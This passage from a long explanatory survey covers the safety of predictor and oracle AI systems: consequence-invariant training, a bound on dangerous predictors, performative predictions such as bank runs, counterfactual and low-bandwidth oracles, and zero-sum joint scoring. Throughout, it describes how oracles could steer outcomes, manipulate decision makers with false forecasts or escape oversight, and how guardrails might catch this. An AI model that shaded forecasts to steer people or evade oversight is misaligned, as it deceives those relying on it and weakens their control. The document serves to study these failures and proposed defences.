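A good target doesn't guarantee a harmless result, because training might reward something besides accuracy. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a Predictor for the effects its predictions would have once it is deployed. The rule covers the loss, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the choice of which saved version to release.

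The last of these is easy to overlook. A company might install five versions of a flood forecaster in five towns and keep the one with the best record after a year. If one version had found a way to influence its town's dam, the company would probably keep that one. It would then have selected for control without writing a reward for it. Under the rule, the company may add the year's floods to the data for a new training run, but it may not use them to choose which version to keep.

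The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, it may estimate how many people would leave if the town published a forecast of 80%. Training can penalize errors in that estimate, but not the evacuation itself.

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to state the rule mathematically. They consider all the ways of shuffling possible futures that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. Consequence-invariant training treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. An objective that rewarded one future over an equally probable one would violate this condition, because the shuffle would change the reward. They prove that the posterior satisfies the condition.

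They illustrate this with a marker that moves one place left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each move, the Predictor publishes the probability that the marker will go right. If it publishes any probability between 25% and 75%, the marker then moves right with exactly that probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the marker without making an inaccurate forecast.

Suppose it wanted the marker at +10. It would have to favour moves to the right from everywhere below 10, for example by forecasting 70% at +3 and also at −3. Now swap left and right. Nothing in the prior distinguishes the original line from its mirror image, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image answers at mirror-image places. If it forecasts 70% for a move to the right at +3, it must forecast 70% for a move to the left at −3. Writing b(z) for the amount by which the forecast at position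 z exceeds 50%, the condition is

b(−z) = −b(z).

At 0, the forecast must be exactly 50%. At −3, the Predictor now pushes the marker away from +10, so it can't bring the marker there from every starting point.

The same condition permits some steering. A Predictor that forecasts 30% at +3 and 70% at −3 satisfies it perfectly, yet keeps pulling the marker back to 0. Holding something steady is a form of control, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists simplifying or controlling the world to make questions easier among the problems with oracles. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their example doesn't protect against targets in the middle. In a variant, the line becomes a ring and the starting point is random. No position is then special, so the Predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

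How much this protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. A shuffle can't simply exchange a 60% chance of a flood with a 40% chance of a dry week, because the two aren't mirror images. Bengio and colleagues find many symmetries in random noise, such as future coin flips, but they don't analyse how well these protect against steering a river or an election. They also leave open exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

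Consequence invariance, like offline training, never rewards a model for taking over the camera's feed. It does not resolve Langosco's last worry, that a capable model would use any new ability to improve its accuracy. Addressing that worry requires asking which kinds of network are likely to result from training.

### The probability of a dangerous predictor

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two safe states. It starts with random weights, which are too incoherent to pursue anything, and moves towards a posterior that has no aims. Real training always stops before reaching that posterior, so the finished Predictor lies somewhere between the two.

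The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns the chance that this Predictor is dangerous. The designers first name a harm, such as the system's escape from human oversight or a concentration of money, computing power or influence beyond some limit. Instrumental convergence would lead one to fear these outcomes. A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of that harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers, taken together, still raise the odds of the harm by more than the designers allow, compared with never answering at all. This usually requires the Predictor to underestimate harm repeatedly, in a way that lets one harmful course of events continue.

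The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. It then uses two quantities. R_shell describes networks before training. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. C_bad describes what training adds, and is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

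P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound.

The bound depends heavily on C_bad. Suppose, purely for illustration, that R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

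Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

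The paper calls this calculation a heuristic, and its theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful because a single cause can produce many errors. For example, one fault could lead a Predictor to halve every estimate of added harm, producing thousands of such errors. A hidden goal could also produce many errors at once. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors would also be less rare if their errors lay in directions where the loss hardly changes.

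A thought experiment from the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* helps to separate the two factors. A commenter imagined developers who, instead of using ordinary training, draw random weights until they find a network with low loss. The commenter didn't think people would regard this as safer. In terms of the theorem, the procedure has a C_bad of 1 because it favours no network over another in the same band. All of the risk then comes from R_shell, so anyone who finds the procedure alarming doubts that accurate networks are rarely dangerous.

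The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. If training receives no signal about what its Predictors would cause, nothing directly steers it toward the dangerous ones, and it could concentrate on them only through an accidental correlation. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues require that training not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors, and they argue informally that such Predictors are rare. They also say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

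They offer a weaker result for readers who reject the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe in the limit. This doesn't establish that the Predictor is safe at any particular stage before the limit, and it requires showing that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to a harmful outcome.

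The theorem also leaves out harm from honest mistakes, where the Predictor lacks data or computing power and its errors aren't coordinated. It doesn't cover people who misuse accurate answers, groups of Predictors that interact, or the safety of agents built around a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to check whether training favours dangerous Predictors. Researchers would train many Predictors and label those that underestimate some stand-in for the real harm. Among Predictors with nearly the same loss, they would then test whether any information available to the training procedure predicts the label, such as the direction in which training is about to adjust the weights, the remaining errors, or how sharply the loss changes nearby. If such features predict the label well, training could be favouring dangerous Predictors through them, and C_bad may be large.

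In a companion test, researchers search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it, because the researchers might have missed them.

### Chess moves and plans

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts a chess-playing AI, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, with an ordinary classifier, which has no goal. A critic in the discussion of the paper gave the example of a classifier trained to rate chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the move it rates highest, the classifier becomes a chess player, although its weights are the same and the only difference is that people call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

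The critic is right that the classifier and the line of code that plays its highest-rated move together make a player. But the distinction between prediction and control still applies to the classifier itself. Suppose a bug makes the code play the lowest-rated move instead. A classifier that learned from a fixed archive of games would give the same ratings as before, and the combination would lose. If training had instead rewarded the classifier for winning games through the buggy code, it would have learned to give the worst moves the highest ratings, because its ratings would then depend on how the code uses them.

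Bengio and colleagues accept that their system as a whole may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't, and they want any such agency to be in ordinary code that people can inspect.

People may also ask for something more useful than a probability. Another commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that many users would ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then install it. The commenter wondered whether an oracle trained only for truth might push the world in some direction when used this way.

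An accurate answer can contain optimization, because a true answer to a request for the best plan is an optimized plan. Suppose a town asks an oracle how to keep its river below two metres for the next century. A plan that works for that long may well include buying the land upstream, stockpiling spare parts and making it hard for later councils to take over the river gates. The plan includes these steps because they help keep the river low. Under instrumental convergence, an agent with that goal would be expected to take the same kinds of steps. The oracle can produce the plan without wanting any of this, and the plan starts to affect the river when the town follows it.

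A search for plans also makes rare mistakes matter more. Suppose a program uses the Predictor to rate a million gate schedules, and the Predictor rates nearly all of them correctly but gives ten bad ones 99%. If the best sound schedule receives an accurate 97%, the program returns one of the bad ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when someone optimizes for it. The paper proposes that the system keep track of its uncertainty and act cautiously. The 2026 theorem, though, doesn't cover honest errors like these ten.

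In the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the design's defender agreed that users can make an oracle more agentic by asking it for plans or by connecting it to the world in a loop, but thought the plans much less worrying. One reason to agree is that a written plan doesn't change when someone resists it. People can read it before acting, compare it with others and stop halfway. In a loop, the system observes what they did and can produce a new plan that accounts for their resistance. The advantage of a written plan shrinks if nobody understands it, as with the DNA sequence in Yudkowsky's example.

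### Agency as a matter of degree

The defender replied more broadly that agency lies on a spectrum, and that a system's place on it depends largely on training. On this view, a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over longer periods and gives the system quicker feedback from its surroundings. It also becomes more likely as the system's outputs must affect more of the outside world to produce the outcome.

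A competent system trained to take many actions a second for years and learn from a company's share price is almost certain to be a powerful agent. Current language models that learn from rewards are far from that extreme, since their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world. At the opposite extreme, training scores each output directly and ignores its effects. The flood formula is trained this way, while a system that learns from its live Friday scores and can reach the dam is considerably closer to the first extreme.

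A system's place on the spectrum affects how likely it is to be an agent, but does not determine whether it is one. A developer could make an agent at the low end by training a network to copy the outputs of a system from the high end. The defender also accepted that a network might turn out to be an agent by accident, but saw no reason to think this equally likely everywhere on the spectrum.

The critic agreed that the spectrum exists and that the Scientist AI proposals push in the right direction, but thought the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. A system that predicts agents over long periods has to learn how agents get what they want, and one that predicts deceptive agents well might use what it has learned to deceive. The critic expected most of the proposed safeguards to fail against a system with superhuman abilities.

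Another commenter argued that because agency is useful, a system at the low end may need more computing power to reach a given ability, such as finding a cure for cancer. If more computing power also makes hidden agency more likely, some of the safety gained by the choice of training is lost. The commenter didn't know which effect would be larger, suspected that the answer might depend on the ability, and left open whether anyone could work it out without experiments. A developer who needs only reliable flood forecasts can stay at the low end and use the extra computing power, but one who has to match a rival's most capable system may not be able to.

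The defender's argument also assumed that an oracle's answers don't affect whether those answers are true. That holds for questions about a river, which a forecast doesn't change, but it often fails for questions about people. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence what they do, and once they act on the answer, it becomes one of the causes of the events it describes.

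## Answers that change the outcome they predict

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine whose only objective is to make accurate predictions. The machine can't trade shares, but people trade on its forecasts: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." It can therefore be right about the market either by predicting what traders would have done anyway or by issuing a forecast that traders then make true.

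A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. The dam controller needed access to the gates to improve its score, but an oracle that makes performative predictions can improve its score as long as people read them.

### A bank run that depends on the forecast

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simplified version of this case, if the newspaper prints a probability p, the run happens with probability

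0.3 + 0.5p.

Publishing a forecast of 0% leaves a 30% chance of a bank run, perhaps because some depositors are already nervous, and publishing 100% raises the chance to 80%. If a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.3 + 0.5p, the only forecast that is still accurate once published is 60%, which is called a fixed point because publishing it produces a 60% chance of a run.

Now suppose the oracle prints whichever number gives it the best expected Brier score. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

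q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability, q. A forecaster with no influence on the event can reduce only the second term, so it does best by stating q. Here the printed forecast changes q, so it affects both terms.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected score (lower is better) |
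|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 100% scores best, even though it makes the chance of a run only 80%. With the honest forecast of 60%, the chance of a run would be 60%. Raising the forecast from 60% to 100% improves the score because it adds 0.04 of inaccuracy but removes 0.08 of uncertainty.

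The oracle steers towards whichever outcome it can make more predictable, rather than towards bank runs as such. If the formula were 0.2 + 0.5p, the fixed point would be 40%, but the best-scoring forecast would be 0%, which would calm depositors and leave a 20% chance of a run.

How far the oracle steers the outcome depends on how strongly people react to its forecast. If the fixed point stays at 60% but each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of a run by only 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is about 63%. The true chance is then about 61%. This dishonest forecast improves the oracle's expected score by less than 0.001 compared with the honest forecast of 60%.

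### Rewarded forecasts and refitted forecasts

The oracle in the table compares numbers by what would happen after printing each one. Analysts could instead keep refitting a model to the frequency observed after the last number was printed. Suppose a newspaper covers many similar banks and starts by printing 100% for all of them. Runs follow at 80% of the banks, so the analysts refit the model and print 80%. With further refits, the frequency falls to 70%, 65% and then 62.5%, halving the gap to 60% each time. Starting from 0% also leads to 60%, through 30%, 45% and 52.5%.

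Each refit matches the latest frequency as if the prediction could not change it. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several procedures of this kind, including repeated gradient descent, lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price.

The two kinds of training behave differently at a forecast of 60%. At that forecast, runs happen 60% of the time, so a procedure that fits recorded outcomes makes no correction on average. A procedure that tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well would move up to 70%, which has a better expected score (0.23, against 0.24 for 60%), and then continue higher. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study how to make training behave like the first procedure. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a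 quantity, here the probability that results from the forecast, as a constant when adjusting a model's weights.

Readers of Demski's story arrived at a similar distinction while debating it. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought that an ordinary predictor would treat itself like any other object in the world and not look for self-fulfilling prophecies. Lukas Finnveden replied that a model that could account for its own influence would make better predictions, so training would favour it. Maxwell turned out to be imagining training on a fixed dataset, while Finnveden was imagining a machine that makes live forecasts and learns from what happens next. Finnveden expected live training to produce fixed points. The bank example suggests that live training could also push a forecast past the fixed point to a false 100%.

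Developers might not notice that they have created such an incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways steering could arise even if nobody adjusts a model's weights based on its influence. The model might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep the forecasters with the best records, a practice that consequence invariance would forbid. A model trained only on historical data might also generalize badly once people read its predictions.

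Refitting removes the reward for steering, but the forecasts still affect people. In the original newspaper example, Oesterheld and colleagues use a curved response with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Refitting leads to 10% from any first guess below 60%, and to 90% from any guess above it. If two newspapers used this method but started at 55% and 65%, the first would end up with a calm town and the second with a probable bank run. An oracle that chose its forecast to get the best Brier score would cause a worse outcome than either newspaper. It would print 100% and make a run about 95% likely, even though an honest forecast of 10% was available.

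A predictor can also drift towards one outcome without modelling its own influence. Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in the discussion of Maxwell's post. A machine announces A or B at random, in proportion to how likely its past observations make each one. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. When it announces B, B always happens. The occasional failures of A make the machine more likely to announce B, until it announces only B. Demski described a similar process involving a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. The person's habits become more regular and the machine learns them better, so the two settle into a pattern without either seeking it.

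Some questions have no fixed point. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and only 20% die. If analysts then refit the model to predict 20%, the patients lose the care and 90% die, so refitting never settles. An oracle choosing its best-scoring answer would say exactly 70%, which is just low enough to withhold the care. Withholding it leads to the most deaths, but the oracle's answer is then only 20 points below the actual death rate of 90%, for an expected score of 0.13.

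A fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when people act on it, can be accurate and still be a poor guide. If a grocer stocks exactly the number of loaves forecast to sell and sells them all, the forecast was right, even if customers wanted twice as many.

### What better scoring rules can achieve

The problem in the bank example can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if, when the forecast can't affect the outcome, only the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers use when they first train language models on text. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a way for the forecast to influence the outcome that makes that probability the only fixed point, while a different forecast scores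 better.

The proof idea in the supplement to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* starts with a world where any probability the oracle prints becomes the true one. Every forecast is then honest, but some score better than others because some events are easier to predict. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.09. If the oracle's influence is slightly weaker, printing 60% might still produce a probability of exactly 60%, while printing 90% produces 88.5%. The 90% forecast is then slightly false, but its expected penalty is about 0.10, still much lower than the 0.24 for the honest forecast of 60%.

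Such cases are common. Near an honest forecast, a small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, because the error is squared, but it changes the uncertainty roughly in proportion to its size. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, an honest forecast can therefore score best only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the probability is exactly 50%, where uncertainty is highest. (Forecasts of 0% and 100% are a separate case, because they cannot be exaggerated further.) Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth scoring rules. If the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a suitably varied set of smooth patterns, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point is zero, again leaving aside the extremes.

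The errors need not be small. The same researchers simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear patterns of influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast differed from the probabilities it produced by an average of 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared errors). The simulations are highly simplified, so they indicate what is possible but don't estimate how large a real oracle's errors would be.

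For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can solve most of the problem. If the designers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the event, they can choose a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like. But the rule has to penalize errors very unevenly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that works has this defect, and that it grows exponentially as the designers ask for more accuracy. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained on such a rule might become much less accurate at the probabilities where the stakes are low. If there are several fixed points, the rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest.

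The right scoring rule alone can bring an oracle close to an honest answer when a question has two possible outcomes, such as "Will this bank fail?", but not when it has three or more, such as "Which of these three banks will fail first?" With three or more outcomes, for any given limit on the answer's influence, there is some amount of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is weak, this error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

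### Diagrams of an oracle's incentives

The calculations so far depend on particular numbers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to spot the problem without numbers. The paper represents the agent's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world as points, with an arrow wherever one thing causally affects another. The agent has an intervention incentive on a fact if being able to control that fact would raise the highest expected reward it could achieve.

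Their theorem applies once we remove any arrows that carry information the agent doesn't need for its best decision. An intervention incentive on a fact is then possible exactly when a chain of arrows leads from that fact to the reward. "Possible" means that the arrows allow the incentive for some choice of numbers. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

A question-answering system's reward depends on whether its answer turns out to be correct, and so on the state of the world. This gives the system an incentive to influence the world. Its answers give it a means of doing so, because people read them and react. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week, which scares off investors and causes the bankruptcy.

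If the diagram is complete, an incentive that the system has no means to act on is harmless. As they put it, we may wish that gravity were weaker, but we can't do much about it. But real diagrams leave things out, and a system might find a way to act on the incentive that its designers forgot to draw. The test also assumes a system that chooses its answers to maximize reward. The flood formula doesn't choose anything, even if it has readers and a record of past errors.

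The diagram suggests two repairs: cutting the arrow from the world to the reward, or cutting the arrow from the answer to the world. If both were cut permanently, nobody could train or consult the oracle.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle that is rewarded only for the accuracy of answers nobody has read. Each time someone asks it a question, a random event determines what happens to the answer. Usually people read the answer, but only after the system has shut the oracle down and given it a reward of zero, whatever it said. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

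The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the probability that the event happens if the answer stays hidden. No answer can change that probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible message would persuade people to release it. Sending that message would still gain the oracle nothing, because its reward is already set to zero by the time anyone reads the message.

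In the bank example, suppose a run has a 40% chance if the newspaper prints no forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 40%. Printing that answer raises the chance to 50%, so the answer is wrong once people have read it, even though the oracle had no incentive to influence the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, using a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned fixed amounts from 25 down to 0. If people did read it, a company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its error never went away when people did. For a company that would have earned 6, it learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8 when people read the forecast. A forecast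 of 10.5 would have come true.

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and one objection is that such a forecast may be useless. A depositor wants to know whether there will be a bank run now that everyone has seen the forecast in the newspaper, and more training won't make the counterfactual oracle answer that question. The objection is strongest for events that depend mostly on the forecast, and it gets stronger as people rely on oracles more. If a whole industry plans around an oracle's answers, a week without an answer is unusual, and a forecast for that week is a poor guide to ordinary weeks.

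For other purposes, people need the unread forecast. If the intensive care unit learns that a patient has a 90% chance of dying should nobody act on a forecast, it can give extra care to try to prevent the death. But the forecast doesn't show how much the care would help. To find out, the staff would have to give the care during erasures too. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about a medical treatment, where the oracle's answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens.

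Erasures have other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if 1% of answers are erased, it learns from about one question in 100. People must also go without the erased answers, even urgent ones. They can't ask a second oracle the same question instead, because the first would predict this and might answer for a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast. The automatic scoring system must also be safe from manipulation.

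### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case it can answer only "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for a persuasive essay or hidden instructions. People read every answer, and the oracle receives its reward for each question before the next one. It must maximize only the current reward, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that look harmless but are dangerous together.

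This design can handle questions whose answers people can judge only afterwards. Suppose the oracle must pick the most promising research project from a list. The funder could pay for that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that comparison is subjective.

A short answer can still bring about what it predicts. Suppose the newspaper lets the oracle say only that there will be a run or that there won't, and readers react as they would to forecasts of 100% and 0%. Without any answer, the chance of a run is 40%, so "no" is the better guess. But once the answer is published, "yes" would be right 80% of the time and "no" only 70%. The oracle therefore says "yes", which raises the chance of a run from 40% to 80%.

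Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. The bank question fails this condition, but the newspaper can know that in advance only if it understands how its readers will react, which is part of what it wanted the oracle to work out.

The restriction also limits how much people can learn. If the designers trust messages of up to five bits, the oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two oracles could each give half of a longer answer, chosen from 1,024 possibilities, but they might coordinate so that two safe halves form a dangerous whole. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

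### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecast changes events through what people do after reading it. An oracle could instead forecast the outcome of each possible response and let people choose. An intensive care unit, for example, would ask for a patient's chance of death with and without extra care. Once the response is fixed, neither probability depends on the forecast.

The oracle now has a different way to steer outcomes, because its forecasts influence which response people choose. If it honestly forecasts a 20% chance of death with care and 90% without, the staff will give care, and its expected Brier score will be 0.16. If it instead claims that care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the staff will withhold care, so the false forecast is never tested. Its honest forecast for patients without care then has a better expected score of 0.09.

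Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike guarantees that the decision maker can always pick the option they prefer. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij reach a similar conclusion in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Forecasting under suitable conditions makes the correct answer well defined, but ordinary proper scoring rules still fail to elicit it. They also identify some settings in which a solution exists.

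*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the impossibility by using at least two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so one can gain only if another loses. Once people choose a response, the uncertainty term in the expected Brier score, q(1 − q), is the same for every forecaster. Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels that term and leaves only the difference in their inaccuracy, so no forecaster benefits any longer from making the patient's fate more predictable.

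The decision maker also needs a rule for dealing with disagreement between forecasters. Taking the most favourable forecast for each option and then choosing the best option works. If one forecaster falsely claims that care is harmful, a rival can forecast 20%, the staff then give the care, and the first forecaster scores worse than the rival. A forecaster that exaggerates the benefits of a bad option also scores worse once people choose that option.

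Hudson proves that, under this rule, the decision maker picks the truly preferred option whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own answers. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. In practice, one forecaster may know something the others don't, and they then can't reliably expose its lies. The basic scheme also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, although choosing somewhat randomly among acceptable options strengthens it. Finally, people have to describe their options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit.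 A forecaster could still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor picks something cheap.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward the models for influencing the choice of action. Models trained without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about the chosen action, but after a while their forecasts across all the actions got worse and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version did so faster than removing the reward for it. No comparable test with real decisions exists yet.

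### Treating publication as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues separate forecasting from choosing what to publish. Training never rewards their Predictor for the effects of its answers, but it can still answer questions such as "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 80%?"

The "if" in that question describes an intervention. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat the printed number as though someone had set it by hand. Learning that a well-informed newspaper has printed 80% would normally be evidence that the bank is in trouble, but here the Predictor should update its view of what depositors will do next and leave its view of the bank's past accounts unchanged.

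For the simple bank, the Predictor would report that printing 0% leads to a 30% chance of a run, printing 60% leads to 60%, and printing 100% leads to 80%. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, looks for a number that remains true after publication and releases 60%. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's answer, this one accounts for how readers react to it. The search also differs from the rewarded oracle's because it runs in code that people can inspect and looks for consistency instead of the best expected score.

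The Predictor has to model how people react to its forecasts, but its training data may contain few examples of such reactions. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, safe situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. What the Predictor learns from these situations may not apply to a national bank run.

Bengio and colleagues' design also leaves a choice between fixed points. In the version of the bank example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, all three forecasts would be honest, but each would lead to a different future. The design has the scaffold choose which one to publish, following explicit rules that people have checked, such as preferring the safer option. This is world-directed optimization, but it is done openly and toward an aim that people have chosen.

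If no fixed point exists, they suggest that the scaffold could release the forecast closest to the probability that results from releasing it. In the intensive care unit that forecast is 70%, which leads to a 90% chance of death, a gap of 20 points. Lower forecasts also lead to 90%, so their gaps are larger. Higher forecasts lead to the extra care and a 20% chance of death, a gap of more than 50 points. The suggested rule therefore picks the same answer as the oracle that maximizes its score, and the patients don't get the extra care. The proposal's separate check for harmful answers might reject this forecast, depending on how the designers define harm and what the staff would do without a forecast.

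The staff would be better off with the Predictor's full set of answers than with any single number. They would see that forecasts up to 70% lead to a 90% chance of death and higher ones to a 20% chance, and they could order the care. To produce those answers, the Predictor has to work out how people would respond to each forecast it might give. An oracle would need the same knowledge to manipulate them.

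## Whether predictors plan internally, and what they plan about

To forecast a bank run, an oracle has to predict what people will do, and people plan. Some researchers argue that a system can't predict planners well unless it can plan too. If they are right, an oracle that answers hard questions about people will contain many of the same mechanisms as an agent, even if its builders wanted only forecasts.

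The argument came up in a debate about AI systems that choose each action by whether people would approve of it. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* records the suspicion that such systems might "turn out to be goal-directed agents after all", which also applies to predictors.

### Predicting someone who plans

Part of a mathematician's work on a hard problem is choosing what to think about next: how to split the problem up, which part to try first and when to abandon an approach. Suppose a predictor has to forecast the answer that the mathematician will reach after two weeks. Simulating every cell of the mathematician's brain would take far too much computing power. The predictor could instead split the problem into parts and solve them itself, but if it chose unhelpful parts, it would waste most of its computation and get the forecast wrong. To forecast the answer reliably, it must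 choose lines of thought about as well as the mathematician does, although its steps may look quite different.

The argument is strongest when the person thinks for a long time. Recognizing familiar patterns may be enough to predict what someone will say after a minute's thought. One rule of thumb is that a network can learn directly to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.

Weather forecasting may need little planning. The flood simulator could use a small network to decide which clouds to simulate in detail, and training could reinforce that network according to how much each extra simulation improved the forecast. This is a primitive kind of planning that engineers already know how to build. Forecasting the result of several hours of a person's original research seems to require much more planning, because the predictor has to find a good way to work through a problem that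 nobody has solved.

Sceptics reply that a predictor doesn't need a built-in ability to plan in order to predict planners, just as it doesn't need a built-in weather faculty to predict weather. It can learn a rough model of a person from data. Such a model can predict that a commuter will catch the usual train without having to plan the journey itself. The reply works well for routine behaviour but less well for research, where a rough model of the researcher isn't enough to predict the discovery. It also doesn't rule out a network learning to plan during training. Defenders of the argument worry more about learned planning than about planning that engineers built in, because nobody would know how the learned planning worked.

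A predictor can plan without adopting the aims of the people it predicts. Suppose an oracle forecasts how the town council will set the dam's gates. The council wants the river below two metres, so the oracle works out which settings would achieve that within the council's budget. If voters elect a council that wants deep water for barges, an accurate oracle works out the best settings for barges instead. The aim in its calculation changes with the council, whereas the dam controller would keep pursuing a good score whoever governed the town.

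A predictor can still be dangerous if it plans well but misjudges what people want. Suppose that in dry years, the gate settings that prevent floods also generate the most electricity. A predictor that assumes the council wants to maximize electricity would forecast every decision correctly in those years. In the first wet year, it would forecast settings that generate a lot of electricity and flood the town. If people use this only as a forecast, it is just a wrong forecast. But the council might ask what it would decide after a month of study, then skip the study and follow the answer, carrying out an expert plan for the wrong aim. A fully accurate predictor would not make this mistake, so the danger comes from combining strong planning with imperfect prediction.

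### Look-ahead in a chess network

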